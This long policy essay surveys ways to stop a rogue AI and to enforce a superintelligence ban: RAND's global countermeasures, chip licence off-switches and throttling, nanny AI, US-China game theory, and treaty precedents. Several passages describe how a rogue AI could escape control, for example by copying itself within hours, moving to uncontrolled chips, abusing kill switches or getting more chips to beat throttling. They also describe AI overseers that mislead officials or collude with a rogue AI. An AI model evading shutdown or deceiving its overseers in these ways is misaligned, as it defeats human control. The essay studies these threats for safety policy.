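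Not knowing who is behind an attack could itself be dangerous. The think tank RAND ran an exercise in which participants advised the US president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, correctly identifying the attacker proved key to shaping the international response. A government that mistook a rogue AI for a foreign army's hackers might retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

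### Stopping it worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe for the population and the US government. Vermeer looks only at measures that could have a global effect and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice. He examines three: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools.

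A nuclear weapon that explodes in space sends an electromagnetic pulse towards the ground, where it induces high voltages in anything that conducts. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components. The weapon has to explode below about 100 kilometres to reach this peak, and then only about 100,000 square kilometres receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would therefore take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

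Even then the servers might survive. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The electricity grid is more exposed because its long wires pick up more energy, so the attack could black out whole countries and leave many of the AI's computers intact. Vermeer points out that an AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover while people had lost the power and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks cutting power to the data centres would probably be better, if responders know which ones the AI is using.

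The internet has no off-switch either. It consists of many thousands of separate networks that constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those providers are probably outside the United States, and monitoring software would detect the change and might reverse it automatically.

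The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records had expired. However, the names exist for people's convenience, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

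Physically disconnecting the whole internet is impossible in practice, because it has more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned. Vermeer expects that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would keep working.

A partial shutdown would be better at stopping an AI from spreading than at stopping its copies from cooperating. Over a surviving link of one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to send, while a page of instructions would take a fraction of a second. The shutdown would not by itself remove any copies, so responders would have to hunt for them without the internet. It would also disrupt payments, traffic control and public safety systems.

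The third option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would break into computers, multiply and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to modify themselves to keep up with its defences. A built-in kill switch would let people remove them afterwards, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

A "hunter/killer" AI would instead find and delete the rogue AI's copies. It would have one advantage, since its operators could give it whole data centres while its opponent had to steal computing power. But it must be strong enough to win and remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that it may not be possible to meet both requirements. He still considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, although they are highly speculative. If governments combined the measures, he suggests they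 use the AI tools first, then shut down the internet to limit further spread, and use nuclear pulses only as a last resort. It makes sense to use a hunter/killer AI before the shutdown because it needs the network to reach its targets.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. His study is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular sites, and plans that governments have agreed beforehand. It therefore gives little reason to doubt that responders could stop an AI confined to a few known data centres. Vermeer expects coordinated local and national responses to do more good than a single global strike, if governments prepare them in advance.

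A more hopeful approach is to protect what a rogue AI might attack, so that responders need not find every copy. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper's optimistic view that engineers can design practical safeguards to protect critical infrastructure from a hostile superintelligence. Such safeguards would also help against a superintelligence that obeyed a hostile government. But their designers would have to anticipate the methods of an attacker much more capable than themselves, so the safeguards are more likely to work against AI systems around the human level.

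### Off-switches built into the chips

Chips that ran only with permission would avoid much of this damage. A remote "off" signal is unreliable because the owner can disconnect the chip from the internet or shield it from radio signals. Engineers therefore prefer a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how this could work. Thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, sit throughout the chip, and each controls some essential step, such as routing data between parts of the chip. A block works as follows:

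1. It generates a random number and sends it to an authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key, which creates a licence valid only for that request.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so an attacker gains nothing by restarting it. Reusing an old licence doesn't work either, because the random number has changed. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them.

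Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret project with around a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a state that has the chips is a more ambitious goal, since the state may have helped make them or may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography. Either attacker could bypass the blocks by stealing the signing keys. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key, which would also suit a treaty.

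Refusing licences works less well against a rogue AI than against a smuggler, because the AI may be running on the chips of an honest owner whose licences the authority has no reason to refuse. If the authority does not know which chips the AI is using, it can stop the AI only by refusing licences to everybody, which would also halt most other AI. Refusal is also slow. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop legitimate work, but an AI needs only hours to copy itself elsewhere. Shorter licences would stop the AI sooner but cause more accidental shutdowns.

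A dangerous AI could move to chips that lack the circuits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that existing chips would stay in service for a substantial period after new ones had to carry such controls. Ansari cites an estimate that these controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. By the end of those five and a half to eight years, training a dangerous model may take much less compute.

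An older proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), also by Petrie, might be quicker. It would put the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Existing chips with certain common security features could perhaps support this within a year, and public documents suggest that the H100 has those features. But a check in one place is easier to defeat than thousands of separate ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" that governments could press after chips had reached their buyers, and names forged licences as a key risk.

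Operators may hesitate to shut down a chip on weak evidence because the shutdown also stops any harmless work on it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and their colleagues at Princeton propose a milder measure, throttling, which slows the chip down instead. They looked for ways to limit a chip's access to memory, since a language model constantly moves data in and out of it.

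The best way to slow a model depends on whether it is reading its prompt or writing its answer. When the researchers cut an important on-chip memory to an eighth of its size, the model read 80% more slowly but wrote at nearly the same speed. Making the same memory eight times slower to respond had the opposite effect, slowing writing by 80% and reading hardly at all. The effects settled within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second, and the extra circuits would be tiny.

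The Princeton researchers tested all of this in a simulator of the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. They expect the general pattern to hold on newer chips, although the exact figures may change. They also leave open who or what decides that a model is dangerous. An 80% cut in speed makes the AI take five times as long to do the same work, which might give people time to investigate, but the AI would regain its original speed if it could obtain five times as many chips.

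| Measure | Effect | Evidence so far | Could existing chips use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a data centre's power | Stops every chip on the site | Ordinary practice | Yes |
| Licence check in firmware | Stops the chip when its licence runs out | Design and public chip documents | Possibly |
| Embedded security blocks | The same, with thousands of separate checks | Design | No |
| Throttling | Slows the chip by up to 80% | Simulation of one chip | No |

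In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require technology companies to build an off-switch into their AI systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, supports the act by citing the attack on Hugging Face. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, takes the opposite view. A universal off-switch does carry a real danger, because anyone who gained control of it could hold the world's AI industry to ransom. Petrie also notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently.

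### Could another AI do the policing?

If people are too slow to stop a rogue AI, a stronger AI might stop it for them, or prevent anyone from building one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny" that would keep the world under control while people worked out how to create a superintelligence safely. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* summarises the design as an AI somewhat more intelligent than a human, with access to worldwide surveillance, command of a huge number of robots and an explicit set of goals.

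The nanny is an unusual form of suppression because it is meant to be temporary. According to *Nanny AI*, it would hand over control to another AI at a predetermined time, and people could prompt it to reinterpret its goals. But it would also prevent any technological development that might hinder it. That could include better methods of shutting down AIs, so the nanny might suppress research that people would need if it went wrong. Goertzel acknowledges the risks but thinks the nanny may be a necessary evil.

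Nick Bostrom's broader idea of a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, which can prevent any challenge to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton could enforce a ban everywhere because nobody would be outside its reach. The nanny would be a singleton in practice, or the instrument of one, which makes it an obvious route to tyranny if the wrong people set its goals.

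Creating a nanny AI would also be dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger think it may require a world government, and that countries would probably give up their sovereignty only after a highly visible AI disaster. The alternative is for the first group with a powerful AI to impose it on everyone else. Using an American AI to disable a Chinese project would be an act of war, so China might attack before the AI was ready, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the strategist Herman Kahn's argument that merely building a doomsday machine could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. If two powerful AIs already existed, they might fight each other, with humanity caught between them.

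A less ambitious plan is to use the first powerful AI once and then switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky has given destroying every graphics chip in the world as an example of such an act, though not as an actual plan. Acting once spares people from living under a permanent AI ruler, but the effect lasts only until companies replace the chips. Destroying the factories as well would make the delay much longer, but it would do enormous damage to everything else that depends on advanced chips. The AI would also have to accept being switched off afterwards.

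### The circularity objection

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in 2012 that building a safe "nanny AI" to police other AI projects would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. A nanny AI needs great ability and power because it has to find secret projects anywhere in the world and overpower them. If its goals are even slightly wrong, it becomes the disaster it was meant to prevent. Its makers must therefore know how to align it before they build it, and if they do, they have little need for a ban that gives them time to learn.

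The last step of this argument is the weakest, because an AI that does one limited job safely may be easier to build than one that can be trusted with the whole future. A police AI would have to recognise forbidden projects, stop them without doing much other harm, and obey when people told it to stop, but it would not have to understand everything that people value. Building one would still be very hard, because a system that can defeat every rival can also defeat its operators. But if researchers could solve this narrower problem ten years before the general one, the police AI could stop forbidden projects in the meantime.

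Another reply is that the AIs doing the policing can be weaker than the systems they prevent. Yudkowsky's objection to AIs with capped abilities does not rule this out, since they could still help by preventing the creation of uncapped ones. Stopping a project when it is only a data center takes much less ability than defeating a superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger think a system may be able to be strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control. However, the level of ability required changes as training gets cheaper, because the policing AIs have to find smaller projects and be right nearly every time.

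Some of the safeguards Turchin and Denkenberger suggested are now outdated. For example, they hoped an AI nanny built from enormous neural networks would be too large to leak onto the internet, but a model with a trillion weights now fits on a portable drive.

They also consider a network of many AIs that watch each other, much as the immune system stops single cells from growing without limit, so no single AI would have to be trusted completely. However, AIs trained by similar methods on similar data could share a flaw, or could gain more by cooperating with a rogue AI than by reporting it. The network would also have to be far stronger than any newcomer, so it would work best against a rogue AI that started small.

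The most practical reply is to leave enforcement to people and use AI only to help them. AI systems could search satellite images for hidden data centres, compare chip sales with tax records, or check a laboratory's code for forbidden methods, while human officials decided whom to inspect and when to use force. This largely avoids the circularity objection, because a flawed assistant might miss a violation or accuse an innocent laboratory but could not seize a data centre. However, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates automated auditing of AI development as technologically immature, and an assistant capable enough to be very useful might also learn to mislead the officials.

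Human enforcement has the same limit as the other measures. It can work against projects that take months in buildings that officials can visit, but against an AI that is already copying itself, waiting for a human decision at every step could take too long. Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubted that people with narrow AI tools could keep order for long once human-level AIs were at work. The automatic shutdown that OpenAI wants for severe cases would remove the delay. Mistakenly pausing a company's own agents is much easier to accept than mistakenly bombing a foreign data centre, so automation suits shutdowns inside a laboratory far better than policing other countries.

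## Would the United States and China agree to a ban and keep it?

Nearly all frontier training takes place in the United States and China, and neither can safely use force against the other, so a ban on superintelligence depends mainly on these two governments. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that they could reach an agreement without trusting each other if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But she adds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Both governments would also have to want the agreement, which depends largely on how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

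### The two games

Suppose each government either stops or races to build superintelligence. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 70. If superintelligence arrives safely, the country that built it gets 100 and the other gets 20. When both race, each has an even chance of building it first, so a safe arrival is worth 60 on average to each. A catastrophe that destroys both countries is worth 0. Let *d* be the probability that superintelligence causes this catastrophe, whoever builds it. If either country races, both countries' payoffs are therefore multiplied by 1 − *d*. The table gives the American payoffs, and the Chinese ones mirror them.

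| What the countries do | Payoff to the US if *d* = 10% | Payoff to the US if *d* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 70 | 70 |
| Only the US races | 90 | 50 |
| Only China races | 18 | 10 |
| Both race | 54 | 30 |

If the danger is 10%, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 90 instead of 70 if China stops, and 54 instead of 18 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 54 instead of the 70 each would get if both stopped.

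If the danger is 50%, the United States prefers to stop as long as China stops, because stopping is then worth 70 and racing 50. It still prefers to race if China races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries stopping and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when *d* passes 30%.

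The greater the danger, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will stop. At 50%, the United States should stop if it thinks there is more than an even chance that China will. At 80%, a 14% chance is enough. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the extreme version of this argument. It argues that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to race, and would help enforce a treaty out of fear for its own survival. The page concedes that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but holds that the evidence points to near-certain disaster. The disagreement is therefore mostly about *d*, and a treaty requires leaders to believe that *d* is high, whatever its true value.

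Making restraint more attractive has a similar effect. The blog Continuations argues that a joint slowdown would benefit every AI company, because racing keeps getting more expensive and businesses need years to absorb what current models can already do. If mutual restraint were worth 85 instead of 70, the prisoner's dilemma would end once the danger reached 15%.

In the assurance game, verification only has to show each side that the other has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, it also has to make cheating worse than complying. Suppose the danger is 10%, and inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other country to restart its own programme and race on equal terms. The cheat's payoff is then 54 instead of 90, so complying is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is above 56%. Inspectors could probably reach that detection rate for a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, but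 not for one of 1,000.

The model assumes that the two countries are equally matched and agree about the danger, and the results change if either assumption fails. If Washington puts the danger at 10% and Beijing at 50%, Washington races regardless and Beijing's best reply is to race as well, so one sceptical government is enough to start a race. A country that is ahead may not want an agreement at all, even with perfect inspections. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning and the danger is 10%, a race is worth about 76 to it, compared with 70 if both countries stop. It would prefer a mutual halt only if it put the danger above 17%.

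### What Washington says

President Trump talks as if he expects the United States to win the AI race. The day after Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He blamed the warnings on "negative forces". A day later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

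However, Trump did not reject safeguards. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor assesses it, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. The signers said it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. In December the White House gave the companies until the end of the year to set up the teams and hire the auditors, Reuters reported.

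None of the four layers limits what a company may train or how fast it may improve its models, so a company could comply fully and still race. The Accord might help an agreement with China indirectly by producing auditors with experience inside the laboratories, but it does not give Beijing any information or commitments.

At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same week, he told Fox News that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted regulations, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. The two statements are compatible if he means that each country should regulate its own companies, but a ban would also need international rules.

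### What Beijing says

China's foreign ministry reacted to Amodei's essay with hostility. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* quotes its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The essay was easy to criticize because it asked for Chinese cooperation while warning that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. A government that reads both may well conclude that the slowdown is meant to keep it in second place.

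Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai had raised more specific objections in June, after Anthropic first called for the option of a coordinated pause. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had filed to sell shares three days before the call and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after it. The scholars also doubt that a pause is feasible, arguing that training can take place secretly in private data centres, that AI would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated, and that no agreement could cover the thousands of start-ups and open-source groups. The last objection is weak against a ban on the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford. The objection about secrecy is stronger, at least for a project that a state is hiding.

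The scholars accept that any workable pause would need both countries. Official Chinese policy is not hostile to regulation in general. According to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, Beijing regulates AI tightly at home, with registries of algorithms and compulsory labels on synthetic content, and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Abroad, however, it presents AI as a right to development, which would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that stopped poorer countries from ever training advanced models.

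### What they have agreed so far

The two governments talked about AI several times in the autumn of 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the September discussions, held alongside trade talks, candid and constructive. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi's summit in Washington days later ended without a formal AI agreement. They did agree to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as the administration uses the term.

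On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had been established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the two sides were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. The channel could prevent the mistake that RAND's exercise exposed, in which a government blames a rival for an attack by a rogue AI, but it does not limit either country's AI development.

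Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military operations by itself. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the military agreement. The new understanding widens one from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

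The two countries continued to compete. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and reports his view that American laboratories must keep their lead. Export limits partly work against a ban. They leave China with fewer chips for a secret project, but they also push it to build its own chip industry, which inspectors from an American-led supply chain would know less about.

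Other governments have asked for more. At the United Nations General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) adds that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for cooperation and common testing standards. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control in the same chamber. The Indian Express column notes that the United States, China and India did not join a call by 20 countries and the European Union for human control and possibly a global oversight body.

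### The price of pausing alone

Scher and colleagues put the American lead at about six months, so a longer pause by the United States alone would let the nearest Chinese company catch up. Even a three-month pause would use up about half the lead. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give alignment research an extra year or two, which is two to four times the length of the lead.

The estimate is for catching up. Overtaking would probably take longer, because Chinese developers can learn from the answers and published methods of stronger American models, and they would lose that help once they reached the frontier. Bessent also thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips. The United States could therefore lose its lead in six months without falling far behind for some time afterward. But if it restarted development then, the race would be close. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's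 model, the leader takes the fewest precautions when the race is close and the teams know each other's capabilities.

A pause by one country could be worth this sacrifice if it persuaded the other to follow. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed three years later. The country lost little by doing so, because it kept its nuclear weapons and its generals saw limited use for biological ones. Giving up a lead in AI would be a much larger sacrifice. That would make it a more convincing signal, but American politicians are also much less likely to send it.

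### Agreements short of a ban

Amodei ranks possible agreements between the United States and its rivals by difficulty, as The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* summarises:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to produce biological weapons
2. tests of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement
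4. full pacing or a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development

Only the last of these comes close to a ban. A ban on narrow uses is the easiest to agree on because neither government gains much when strangers learn to make a pathogen, and neither has to give up any military advantage. For the same reasons, agreeing on it would be little evidence that the two could agree on the others.

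The speed limit is the most interesting proposal because it tries to solve the problem of a leader who prefers to race. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with its deterrent, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The payoffs above partly support his argument. If a speed limit halved the danger from 10% to 5% and left the American chance of winning at 80%, the payoff to the United States would rise from about 76 to 80. China's would rise only from 32 to 34, so Beijing would gain from signing but might hold out for terms that reduced its disadvantage.

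The comparison with missiles is weaker on verification. Satellites could count missile silos, but inspectors checking a speed limit on self-improvement would have to read a laboratory's work logs and code to see how it used its own AI systems in research. They would probably have to do this for as long as the limit lasted. The speed limit is therefore harder to check than a halt to large training runs, though it is the agreement a leading country would most readily want. A country that secretly exceeded the limit could also improve its odds of winning, so the agreement would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

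### A standards body without inspectors

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks a binding treaty on the pace of AI is unlikely for now. In a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December, Trager (2026) proposes an international standards body that governments could set up within months. The main model for this body is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 countries created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough, without sending inspectors into banks, and publishes lists of countries that fail. Banks then avoid the listed countries because dealing with them is risky and expensive. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

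An AI body would work similarly. Members would agree on standards, write them into national law, and trade chips, cloud computing and advanced models only with countries that met them. The standards might forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. Companies that supply computing power would provide some of the body's information. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do, because the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory chips.

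PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a related way to apply pressure, proposed by the commentators Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union would make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits.

Trager's design avoids the hardest part of a treaty, since anyone can read a published law, but it gives weaker protection. A government could pass every required law and exempt its own secret laboratory. The FATF's 2022 review found that about three-quarters of the countries it assessed had adequate rules, but most still did poorly at preventing money laundering. FATF pressure also worked largely because listed countries need access to dollars, whereas the countries that most need restraining here are the two largest economies. Dutch lithography machines contain American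 parts, which gives Washington much influence over who may buy them, so a Dutch embargo on the United States is hard to imagine. Trager's proposed body seems better suited to stopping AI development from moving to a badly regulated third country than to making the United States or China stop.

### What earlier treaties achieved

Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, judged that governments had been ineffective in recent decades at regulating dangerous technologies such as autonomous weapons and synthetic biology. The three best-known treaties against weapons of mass destruction are all more than thirty years old.

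The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred the others from acquiring any, with international inspections of their civilian nuclear industries. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, but nine have it today. The treaty is part of the reason, but American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also removed much of their reason to build one.

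This success is less encouraging for a ban on superintelligence than it looks, because Washington and Moscow supported the treaty to restrain other countries. They went on building weapons themselves, and the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. A similar treaty for AI would let the United States and China continue while they stopped everyone else, and either could then build an unaligned superintelligence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent, since two rivals gave up weapons they already had. They destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. The Fudan scholars object that missiles were a stable technology, whereas developers now update frontier models within weeks or months.

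The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons and had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who left for the United States later that year, said he and his colleagues had believed that the Americans were cheating too.

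That belief shows how an agreement fails when neither side can check the other. The Soviet case also counts against the hope that fear is enough, because Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons even though these can spread back to the country that uses them. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that they expect a superintelligence to kill its owner merely by existing, which a stock of anthrax does not do.

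The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the strongest inspections. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes, and they routinely visit ordinary chemical factories without putting companies out of business. Serious violations have still occurred. International investigators concluded that Syria's air force used sarin in 2017, four years after the country joined, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Most armies had come to see chemical weapons as clumsy by the time they gave them up.

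| Treaty | What AI has in common with the banned weapons | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A few countries are far ahead, and the work needs scarce materials that inspectors can trace | The leading countries would have to stop too |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The same knowledge has civilian uses, small teams can hide, and an accident could spread worldwide | The largest projects need huge buildings and a lot of electricity |
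| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors have to enter a large private industry without exposing its secrets | Governments expect much more military and economic value from AI |

Frontier AI training currently most resembles nuclear weapons, because it needs scarce chips and large sites. As training gets cheaper, it will come to resemble biological weapons, where treaties have a much worse record. The record also suggests that inspections can make a ban work among governments that already see little value in the weapon. But none of these treaties persuaded the two leading powers to give up something both expected to decide their rivalry.

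### What the public wants

More than 100,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. They included two prominent Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, so support for a conditional ban extends beyond the West. Signatures show how committed some people are, but polls are better evidence of what a population thinks.

| Poll | Sample | What respondents chose |
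|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed; 5% wanted it as quickly as possible |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | 3,128 US adults | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 5,023 US adults | 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 10% more excited, and 38% equally both |

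The first poll is the most relevant to a ban, but its sponsor campaigns for one, and the 64% includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban. MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) cites a more recent NBC News poll in which 70% of Americans were more concerned than excited. Concern may have risen since Pew's survey, but the gap could also come from the wording, because a poll without an "equally" option pushes undecided people to one side.

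Voters who support safety rules might not accept them if they thought China was still racing. In the Gallup survey, nearly as many people considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries as supported safety rules. An agreement that bound China would satisfy both wishes, but a pause by the United States alone would satisfy only the wish for safety rules.

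Less is known about Chinese opinion. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. Xi does not face a popular election, so a change of mind among a few leaders would matter more than a change in public opinion.

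In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so even a large public majority might not be enough. A president could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but a later president could easily abandon it, as Trump did with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

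## Could enforcing a ban lead to permanent authoritarian rule?

An agreement that the next president can cancel may be too weak to hold back superintelligence for decades, but an authority strong enough to stop every forbidden project may be impossible to remove. It would have to discover what people do in secret, overrule any government that shelters them, and stay in power whoever wins the next election. A ruler with those abilities could also find opponents, defeat rebellions and ignore voters.

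A ban would lead to permanent authoritarian rule only if three conditions were met. Enforcement would have to require power over people in general as well as over chips. Someone would have to use that power for other purposes, and the resulting regime would have to survive whatever has ended earlier tyrannies.

The extreme case is totalitarian rule. In a 2008 book chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes totalitarian governments as ones that try to remake human nature, with an all-embracing ideology, a single party and police terror. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. An ordinary dictatorship, which mainly wants obedience, kills far fewer people, but one that lasted forever would still be a disaster.

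### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for very strong enforcement comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one if people had been able to make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball by luck.

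He hypothesises that at some level of technology civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop crimes that people plan in private, no institution can make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. He considers this an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false.

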